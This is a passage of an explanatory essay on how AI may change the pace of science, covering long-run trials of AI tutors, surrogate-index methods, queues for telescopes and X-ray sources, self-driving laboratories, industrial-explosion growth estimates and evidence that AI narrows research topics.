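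Chetty and colleagues also compared kindergarten classes that did unusually well with classes that did badly, regardless of class size. Being in a class one standard deviation better raised earnings at 27 by about 3%, although the effect on test scores had disappeared by eighth grade. Teachers continued to rate these pupils higher on effort and behaviour, which may explain why they earned more as adults.

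Early gains can also turn into losses. When Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten had more applicants than places, it chose among them at random, and Vanderbilt University researchers followed 2,990 children who applied for 2009 and 2010. At the end of the year, the children with places were ahead by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in the group the researchers tested themselves. The other children caught up during kindergarten and were ahead by third grade. In sixth grade their lead was larger, and the pre-kindergarten children had more disciplinary offences. The oldest children in the study are now about 21, so it is too early to know how the program affected their earnings.

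Boston's preschool lotteries, held from 1997 to 2003, gave the opposite result. Attending preschool made children about 8 percentage points more likely to go straight to college but had no detectable effect on their state test scores. It also reduced some kinds of trouble with school discipline and the law. Across these studies, children's conduct seems to predict adult outcomes better than their test scores do, but this pattern was noticed afterwards and in only a handful of programmes. The Tennessee children's adult outcomes will be a good test of it.

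### AI tutors in 2026

So far, trials of AI tutors have measured only short-term results, as an evaluation of Perry would have at age 5. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half the classrooms, pupils worked in pairs with Google's Gemini tutor, under a teacher's direction, for half of their mathematics lessons over eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, a figure that is large partly because pupils in poorer countries usually learn little in a year. Stronger pupils gained much more. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started the same distance below it gained about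 0.06.

The Tennessee trial lasted much longer and found a much smaller gain. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly chose grades in 18 middle schools to use the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions over two school years. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research would predict for the same website without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the website's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a figure of 0.14, which estimates the effect of a full year of active participation. That is a fair measure of the programme's effect on pupils who stay in it, but it doesn't separate the tutor's effect from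 that of the practice either.

Jing Liu and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 University of Maryland instructors an AI study assistant for their courses in autumn 2025. Among students taking the same courses, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the classes with access, or about 4 points out of 100 according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*. Across the whole sample, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

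The size of the Maryland effect is odd, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it had harmed only its users, each would have lost about 28 points. The university's provost suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the tool may have signalled that AI was acceptable, leading students to use other chatbots. Differences in grading among the 30 instructors could also account for some of the gap.

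Other results are more favourable. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters, and the instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. So the way teachers use a tool probably matters more than whether they have one.

None of these trials can show whether the students will be better off as adults. The Maryland students will reach 27, the age at which STAR measured earnings, in the early 2030s, and most of the Sierra Leonean and Tennessee pupils will reach it around 2040. Even a follow-up of a few months is rare. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, tested more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils a week after they practised. A study of undergraduates by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes also checked whether gains from AI lasted a week.

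### Predicting adulthood from early results

Economists have a method for estimating a long-run effect without waiting for it. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the adult outcome, much as doctors use blood pressure as a stand-in for strokes.

1. Run the trial and measure early outcomes, such as mathematics and reading scores, in both groups.
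2. Find older records of people whose early and adult outcomes are both known. They need not have had the treatment.
3. Use the older records to calculate the adult outcome that usually follows each combination of early outcomes. This prediction is the surrogate index.
4. Calculate the index for everyone in the trial and compare the averages of the two groups.

Project STAR gives a rough example of predicting later earnings from one early outcome. Among its pupils, each extra percentile point on the kindergarten test was associated with about $94 more in yearly earnings at 27, after adjusting for family background. Small classes raised scores by 4.8 points, so the method predicts a gain of about $450 a year, or nearly 3%. The measured gain was roughly zero, but its margin of error includes $450, so even a trial of 11,500 children can't show whether the prediction was right.

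The method needs three assumptions. The first is that treatment was assigned at random, or that researchers can adjust for whatever else determined who got it. The second, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the adult outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. The third, comparability, is that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same adult outcomes, on average, in the trial as in the older records. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot test these assumptions with the data the method starts from, so testing them takes a trial whose participants' adult outcomes are already known.

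GAIN was a job-assistance programme for Californian welfare recipients in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 people got the programme and 1,040 did not, and researchers tracked everyone's employment for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from the first few quarters, using data on 13,725 people in three other places as the older records. The programme actually raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

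| Early data used | Rise in employment so far, in points | Nine-year rise predicted by the index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's advantage shrank over time, so anyone who assumed that the early gain would last would have estimated nearly twice the true effect. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the effect almost correctly, seven and a half years early. The index also predicted that earnings would rise by $239 a quarter, and the true rise was $249.

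This is a success, but on an easy problem. Early employment predicts later employment well, and the first six quarters are themselves part of the nine-year average. A school test and a salary 20 years later are much less closely related. Even in GAIN, the comparability assumption failed its test, because people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less in the long run than people elsewhere with similar early records. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in many trials, which seems the right way to justify trusting them.

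### A treatment the old records never contained

An index based on early outcomes gives a wrong estimate of a treatment's long-term effect when the treatment changes something that matters in adulthood but that those outcomes do not capture. Athey and colleagues give the example of teaching to the test, which raises scores without improving the skill being tested.

AI tutors might make the index wrong in a new way. Suppose a tutor raises pupils' scores by 5 percentile points, worth $470 a year at the STAR rate, but also makes them quicker to give up when they have no help, which costs them $600 a year. The index would predict a gain of $470 when the truth was a loss of $130. Adding a measure of persistence could fix this, but only if both the new study and the older records included one. People who are now 40 didn't learn to read, write or calculate with a machine that could do the work for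 them, so their records can't show how learning that way affects children.

Familiar measures already show signs of drifting. IBTimes UK's *Major Study Reveals 20% Exam Score Drop Among Students* reports on 26,811 secondary pupils in China, where David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu compared those who used AI for homework with those who didn't. The users' homework scores rose by 18% while their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. Pupils weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this, but an index built on homework marks would have pointed in the wrong direction. In an interview with Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, a researcher says that when students use AI on assignments, grades across a whole course may rise above what the students know. If so, an A in 2026 doesn't predict what an A predicted in 2005, and the two can't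 be compared.

### Out of date on arrival

If researchers instead wait until 2040 to learn exactly what Khanmigo did for the pupils of 2025, nobody will be using that version by then. Khan Academy set the tutor to open by default in January 2026, during the trial, and redesigned it more broadly after the trial's last teaching period. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model six weeks into the trial. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the results of its one-semester trial came out in October 2026.

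This is less of a problem in medicine, because a drug that works in 2026 is the same molecule in 2040 and acts on much the same bodies. In education the comparison group also changes. Most of the Perry children without preschool places stayed at home, but many children like them would now go to another preschool, so the same programme might add much less. The labour market, which gives schooling much of its value, changes too. Employers in 2040 may pay more for mental arithmetic than they do today, or may not pay for it at all.

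Faster science elsewhere would make this problem worse. Following pupils from kindergarten to age 27 takes about 22 years. If AI fit a century of technological progress into each decade, those 22 years would contain more than two centuries of progress at the old pace. The adult results would then come from people who started school in a world about as different from that of new pupils as the early 1800s are from today.

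Findings about how people learn should last longer than findings about products. In 2040, pupils will probably still learn more when they attempt a problem before seeing the answer, but it is less certain that any particular tutoring product will still help them. Trials can be designed to produce the longer-lasting kind of finding. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* compares practice with and without AI, and with and without a rule that pupils must master one step before the next, so it provides some evidence about each feature. Combining AI with the mastery rule gave the most encouraging results a week later, though the gains were only marginally significant.

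### What AI can speed up

AI could get much more out of the cohorts that have already grown up. It could transcribe old school reports, code teachers' comments about behaviour, and search for the early measures that best predicted adult outcomes. But to learn whether an index of such measures works for new programmes, researchers need many past programmes with known adult effects, and there are at most a few dozen good ones. Adding pupils from the same programme doesn't help much. Access to tax and health records also depends on laws and consent, however capable the AI is.

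AI tutors make large trials much cheaper, because software can assign pupils to different versions at random and record every answer. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or none. It found equal gains from AI and human tutoring, and researchers can test new models in the same set-up as soon as they appear. Fast trials can produce less reliable results, though. In the trial described in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils revising for school science exams in England gained 0.33 standard deviations from an AI platform, but 31% of those who took the first test never took the second. Dropout was higher in the comparison group, so the remaining groups may not have been alike.

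Sample size matters most for adult earnings, because they vary so much. Among 27-year-olds in the STAR data, the standard deviation of earnings was about as large as the average. Detecting a 3% rise would take 21 ÷ 0.03², or about 23,000 people in each group, by the formula for blood pressure trials. The total of about 47,000 is four times as many as took part in STAR. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khanmigo programme at roughly $15 per pupil per year, so tutoring 23,000 pupils for a year would cost about $350,000. Researchers could then look up everyone's earnings in tax records without having to trace the participants again.

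But a bigger trial would not finish sooner. A study of ageing with 30,000 people can record enough deaths in one year because some of them die every year. Researchers who want to measure the adult salaries of 7-year-olds have to wait until the children grow up, however many they enrol.

Simulated pupils would avoid the wait, and a language model playing a confused 12-year-old may well help a designer find an unclear step in a lesson. It is much less likely to reproduce what happened in Tennessee, where real pupils mostly ignored the tutor. To predict pupils' earnings at 40, it would have to rely on the same historical records as the surrogate index, and those records cover no one who grew up with AI.

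The quickest evidence on actual earnings will come from people about to start work. A trial of AI tutoring for final-year students or adults retraining for a new job could have six quarters of employment data within about two years, as GAIN did. Such trials would provide little evidence about 4-year-olds, for whom the studies above found the widest gap between early and adult results.

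## Laboratories, instruments and money: who gets the scarce capacity

Research projects wait for patients to recover, people to die or children to grow up, but they also wait for each other to finish using shared equipment. A telescope can point at only one patch of sky at once, and two teams can't both have the same week on the same X-ray source. If AI lets scientists design ten times as many worthwhile experiments, the pace of research will depend on how much capacity exists to run them and on who gets it.

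### What runs short when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done at a computer. He then asks what would hold science back, and names four things:

- Selection, which means deciding which of many plausible questions deserve more work.
- Physical access, such as time on an instrument or a specimen to study.
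- Validation, which means working out which claims the evidence supports.
- Institutional choice, which means deciding whether those claims justify action or more spending, and who answers for the decision.

He calls this change the "scarcity inversion" and raises a serious objection to it himself. Choosing questions and checking claims both take reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. He replies that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority has to come from an institution.

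If AI makes reasoning abundant, choosing between experiments is hard mainly because there are more good ones than anyone can run, so the limit is largely access to labs and instruments. Access also largely limits validation, since AI could check the statistics overnight and the remaining work would usually be another measurement. Research would then be short of capacity for physical experiments and of people entitled to make decisions. How much the shortage of decision-makers slows research depends on how many decisions people insist on making themselves. A team of AI agents can make thousands of decisions between two human checks, so DeBardeleben wants people to approve only the consequential ones.

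He illustrates the argument with an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, and only two fit the instrument's schedule. Someone then has to check the measurements against calibration records and the history of each sample before calling either material a success.

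If the agents proposed 100,000 compositions, the programme would still measure only two. Further analysis could improve the choice of those two if the simulations rank materials correctly, but researchers can only check the rankings by measuring materials. To measure four, the programme would need more instrument time or faster measurements.

### Queues for telescopes, X-rays and animals

The James Webb Space Telescope received 1,173 proposals for its first year of observing, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*. STScI (2026), the institute that runs the telescope's science operations, chose 254 programmes from 2,855 proposals for the fifth year. For the sixth, it received 3,639 proposals asking for 138,460 hours, about 18 times the 7,700 it had to offer. A year has about 8,800 hours, so the telescope is already busy most of the time and better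 scheduling can't add much.

Reported demand for ground-based telescopes is rising too. ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, received a record 1,843 proposals in spring 2026, according to the European Southern Observatory's (ESO's) *Record Number of Proposals Submitted for ALMA Cycle 13* (2026). For its own telescopes, ESO (2025) reported about 40% more proposals than usual and twice as many hours requested. That comparison overstates the growth, because the new call covered twelve months and earlier ones covered six.

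Such ratios also overstate the shortage if proposals have become easier to write. Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat (2025) surveyed users of ESO's telescopes and found that 20–30% of the 827 who replied used language models to prepare proposals, while only about 3% used them to review proposals. When anyone can write a respectable proposal in an afternoon, 18 requests per hour may partly reflect how easy it is to apply.

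A better sign of scarcity is how good a proposal has to be to succeed. MAX IV, a Swedish source of intense X-rays, publishes the average score of its proposals and the average score needed to get time. *Results from the Fall25 call for proposals* lists these as 3.70 and 3.71. Six months later MAX IV reported 3.67 and 3.94, so the score needed rose even though the proposals were rated no higher on average.

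| Facility and call | Proposals | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb telescope, fifth year | 2,855 | 254 | 9% |
| MAX IV, autumn 2025 | 454 | 230 | 51% |
| MAX IV, spring 2026 | 497 | 177 | 36% |
| MAX IV, autumn 2026 | 529 | 210 | 40% |

The shortage varies even between instruments at the same facility. In the autumn 2026 call, MAX IV received five proposals for every one it could accept on its FemtoMAX instrument, while there was almost no competition for BioMAX, which researchers use to study protein crystals.

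New facilities take a long time to build. CERN's governing council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first circulated a beam in 2008. The countries building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now plan to start research there in 2034. Upgrading an existing machine can also reduce capacity for a while. LCLS (2025), which runs an X-ray laser in California, offered only its older accelerator for experiments between March and July 2026 because engineers were upgrading the newer one.

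Research animals are also scarce. China had supplied most of the monkeys that American laboratories imported, but it stopped exporting them in early 2020, and prices rose severalfold. A female macaque usually has her first infant at about four years old, so breeders can't make up a shortfall quickly, even with more money. Patients for clinical trials are limited in much the same way.

### What the atomic bomb cost

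Governments can build large facilities much faster when they are determined enough. The US Army chose its site for enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in September 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb less than three years later. People also often cite this effort, the Manhattan Project, to argue against relying on a "country of geniuses".

The Manhattan Project spent about 4% of its budget of almost $2 billion on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, and about 80% on the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium and plutonium. These figures come from the historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management cites in a 2026 column in News India Times. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the country had needed its scientists to make the bomb, but that they could not have made it alone.

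By this measure, free and instant physics would have saved 4% of the money. But the share of a budget spent on thinking doesn't show how much good thinking is worth. The Army built two uranium plants that used different methods, partly because nobody knew which would work. Each cost around half a billion dollars, and soon after the war the Army shut most of one because the other was cheaper to run. Knowing this in 1942 might have saved up to a quarter of the budget, six times what Los Alamos cost. It might not have saved time, because the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb passed through both plants.

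### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, the tech journalist Albergotti (2026) expects robots to let every laboratory work around the clock, including on tasks such as handling mice. A laboratory that now works 40 of the week's 168 hours could get up to 4.2 times as much out of its equipment. The Webb telescope and most X-ray sources already run day and night, so they would gain far less.

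The clearest result so far comes from OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, which connected the GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's robots to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins using the contents of broken-open cells. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system cut the cost per gram by 40% and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%. It ran 36,000 experiments in six months, according to R&D World. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* estimates that such laboratories can run thousands of reactions while a human team runs dozens, and says the cost of the chemicals becomes the limit at that scale.

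This is real progress, but on a problem well suited to automation. The mixtures contained no living cells, so nobody had to wait for anything to grow. The system worked on one protein, a glowing one that laboratories often use as a benchmark. A robot can also run a thousand mixtures side by side much more easily than a thousand surgical operations on mice. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) therefore recommends that reports of throughput state how long each batch took, how many devices ran in parallel, and what resources failed attempts and retries used.

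A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step procedure without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. People correct small slips without thinking, while most laboratory robots still do fixed tasks in fixed places, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). A laboratory with five instruments may also need five separate software interfaces and custom code to connect them, according to the same review.

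*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) finds that self-driving laboratories fail more often because the software chose an impossible experiment, such as a mixture that clogs the dispenser, than because it chose one slightly worse than the best available. Instruments also drift and chemicals age, so a recipe that worked in March may fail in May. Mistakes in chemistry often can't be undone, according to *LabRobFail* (2026), so a robot can't always try again with the same sample.

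Silent errors are worse, because the software learns from bad data and uses it to design the next experiments. *AEGIS* (2026) gives the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that set out to make 58 compounds and reported success with 41, or 71%. Chemists who re-examined the results in 2024 argued that the automated analysis had misidentified some of the products and that none of them was new. So A-Lab had plenty of robot time, but its validation was weak.

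Engineers are working on ways for automated laboratories to recover from failures. The software described in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) automatically restarts a failed series of experiments, unless the fault would happen again, as with an impossible recipe. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues had people rescue a robot arm by remote control (*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, 2026). The operators finished an interrupted transfer, put back a missing vial holder, and picked up a vial that the arm had dropped. It was a small study, but if one person could rescue robots in ten buildings, each building would have much less need for its own technician.

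### Robots that build robots

Automation lets existing laboratories do more, and some researchers expect robots to build many more laboratories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving estimates how fast this could happen. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and can therefore control robots well enough to replace manual workers too. He then uses official American tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

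Binder argues that the economy grows slowly today because extra factories are useless without extra workers. If factories can make robot workers, most of their output can go into building more factories. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. From the tables, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

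Others get similar figures by rougher methods. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That figure multiplies guesses for the gains from more productive workers, better-run organisations and more people doing manual work. Robots would then double in number about once a year, though their last doubling took six years, according to the essay. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the one to three years it takes to build a power station or a high-tech factory. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would double about every two and a half years.

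The slow start matters most for the claim that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in ten years, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year from the start. It would pass ten times its present size only in the eighth year. If laboratories grew at the same pace, most of the new ones would open late in the decade, and any of their experiments that needed several years would finish after the decade ended.

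In reply to objections, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He also argues that if one country banned the robots, another would gain by allowing them. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* raises a physical limit on growth, since a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to build a copy of itself before it can double.

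Laboratories also need more than machinery. Robots could mass-produce microscopes and incubators, but they can't make macaques mature faster or create more people with a rare disease. The whole argument also assumes AI that can do everything a person can, which requires more than reasoning well.

If physical capacity grew, the ceilings in Jones's formula would rise with it. With unlimited thinking at θ = −1, research would go 3.3 times as fast with today's equipment and staff, and 33 times as fast with ten times as much of both. These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find.

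### Ranking experiments by what they teach

Until capacity grows, somebody has to choose. One way is to rank experiments by how much each is expected to teach per hour of instrument time. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. If an experiment has a clear yes-or-no answer and the chance of a yes is p, then

expected information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

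A test teaches little on average when everyone already expects its result. Suppose a programme like DeBardeleben's has 35 hours on an instrument and five proposals that together need 55 hours.

| Proposal | Chance of a yes | Hours | Bits | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test of an unlikely alloy | 10% | 5 | 0.47 | 0.094 |
| Test of a new ceramic | 25% | 10 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Long test of a promising alloy | 50% | 20 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
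| Safety check on a part needed next month | 90% | 10 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Test of an assumption behind all the simulations | 2% | 10 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The top three fill the 35 hours and yield 2.28 bits of information. If the programme dropped the long alloy test, it could do the other four in the same time and gain 1.89 bits. It would lose about a sixth of the information, but it could run the safety check and might discover that its simulations are wrong.

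The formula counts every bit equally. It gives the safety check the same 0.47 bits as the quick alloy test, although a wrong guess about the part might hurt someone. It also undervalues the last test, where a yes would change the plans for everything else. Because people think a yes is very unlikely, the test provides little information on average, at most 0.14 bits even after counting its consequences for the other tests. A better ranking would weigh each result by the decisions it could change, which requires someone to judge what those decisions are worth.

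The probabilities in the second column are also guesses. If the assumption had a 20% chance of being wrong, not 2%, its test would rise to 0.072 bits per hour and third place. AI models trained on the same papers may share the assumption and therefore agree on the 2%. DeBardeleben recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn what the rest of a programme takes for granted, and using several different models to propose experiments. He also quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg's old point that deciding which good science deserves support requires a view about what is valuable. A ranking rule still depends on such a view but makes it harder to see.

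AI can still do much of the sorting. ESO already asks applicants to review each other's smaller proposals, which leaves its expert panels with 30% of the proposals and 76% of the hours requested. *AstroReview* (2025) describes AI agents that picked out accepted telescope proposals with 87% accuracy. When few proposals succeed, a system that accurate can still recommend many that were rejected. If it recognised 87% of Webb's 254 successful proposals and wrongly passed 13% of the rest, it would recommend about 560, including roughly 340 that the committee had turned down. Past decisions are also only a guide to what committees like.

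AI reviewers may also favour AI applicants. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, compared plans for eight research projects, each written once by people and once by each of three AI models. Human reviewers rated the two kinds about equally, while two newer AI models scored the AI-written plans about one point out of five higher than the human-written ones. The test covered only 32 plans, but a bias of that size would decide most close contests for instrument time.

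### Data centres or laboratories

Mukunda puts the capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at roughly $760 billion, most of it for AI. The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research, has about $48 billion a year. The Webb telescope cost about $10 billion over 25 years, so the four companies plan to spend enough in one year to pay for 76 of them. Total US spending on research and development, including private research, is more than $900 billion a year, which makes the comparison less lopsided. Most data centres serve paying customers and do no science.

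Geoffrey Miller argues from such figures in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* that moving the hundreds of billions of dollars a year now going into superintelligent AI to longevity research would raise that field's funding at least 100-fold and would probably solve the problem of ageing much faster.

The US National Institute on Aging spends about $4.5 billion a year, more than half of it on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for duplicated effort, spending a hundred times as much would produce only about 32 times the progress, and only if there were a hundred times as many people able to do the work. Trials in 40-year-olds would still take decades.

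Miller's argument is much stronger for small amounts. The metformin trial, which has gone unfunded for a decade, would cost at most $70 million, or less than 0.01% of the four companies' budgets. And if AI does make thinking abundant, experiments should become the better investment. Suppose thinking makes up 70% of research and becomes 100 times as plentiful. In Jones's formula at θ = −1, 1% more experiments would then speed up research by 0.98%, and 1% more thinking by 0.02%. (At θ = 0 thinking would still be the better buy, at 0.7% against 0.3%.)

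This is a reason for governments to start early on laboratories, animal colonies and trial networks, which take years to build. If governments wait until the queues are obvious, the new capacity will arrive late. The companies' investors aren't necessarily making a mistake, because thinking isn't 100 times as plentiful yet, and they hope to make it so by building data centres.

### More papers, fewer topics

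How scientists use AI affects which experiments they propose. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked its classifications against experts' judgements. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't.

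To measure the range of subjects, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how wide an area a sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others. Papers citing the same AI work also engaged with one another 22% less. The UChicago Data Science Institute's account of the study, *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, describes "lonely crowds" that gather round popular topics without building on each other's work, and suggests encouraging AI that helps to collect new data.

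AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrower range is unlikely to have narrowed science as a whole much so far. Most of them used older techniques such as image classifiers, which need large datasets, and scientists in fields with large datasets were more likely to adopt them. Hao and colleagues found that the gains in output held when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious people may still adopt new tools sooner.

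*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that papers using AI methods concentrated on fewer topics and that journals retracted them more often. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science and concluded that language models have raised the share of papers reporting only positive findings. That would waste laboratory time, because teams may well repeat failed experiments they never hear about.

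*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found nearly the opposite, that research using AI was more novel and more cited, especially when scientists adapted the AI to their own field. Both findings could be true, since individual papers could combine ideas in unusual ways while the papers as a group concentrated on the same few areas.

The pattern may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. In these models, weak AI makes it easier to work in familiar territory, so scientists stay there. Once AI can bridge large gaps, scientists gain more from exploring further away. The data mostly describe the weak-AI case.

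### Could AI slow science down?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Hao and colleagues in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by any measure they know of. They call this the production-progress paradox. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

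They give several reasons why AI could make things worse:

- Scientists can read only so many papers, so a flood of new ones pushes them towards work that is already famous, and unusual ideas go unnoticed.
- Universities reward the number of papers, which AI makes easier to raise.
- Many scientists write poor software, and reviewers rarely check it. Errors in machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots became common.
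- Accurate predictions can keep a wrong theory alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets well by adding more circles to their orbits.
- Solving a problem without understanding it may leave nobody able to ask the next question.

The attention argument is the most relevant to scarce capacity, but it assumes that people do the reading. An AI system can read every paper in a field, and could bring the neglected ones to the people who allocate instruments. It might also just recommend the famous ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor think Google Scholar already does. Nobody has a good measure of progress, which casts doubt on both the paradox and the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and they also think AI could help if scientists used it to find errors.

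A reader objected that the essay answers a claim nobody made, because the AI leaders it quotes are talking about future systems very different from the July 2025 models on which it is based. Narayanan or Kapoor, whichever of them posted on the forum, then changed the introduction for clarity. The objection is fair to the essay's point about flawed software, and probably to its point about poor judgement, since better AI might fix both. It doesn't answer the point about incentives, because a university that counts papers will reward whoever has the best machine for writing them. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* takes up the toll-booth comparison to ask why the booth is there at all.

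Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes the risk of "hypernormal science", in which AI gets better at predicting within existing theories and nobody replaces them. Its best example is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. Farr thought bad air caused the disease, and found that people on low ground died more often. The pattern was real, because low ground was near the polluted Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the deaths more accurately, but its predictions would still have fit the bad-air theory, because the records were about air and height. To find the cause, someone had to spend time collecting different data, as John Snow did by going house to house asking which company supplied the water.
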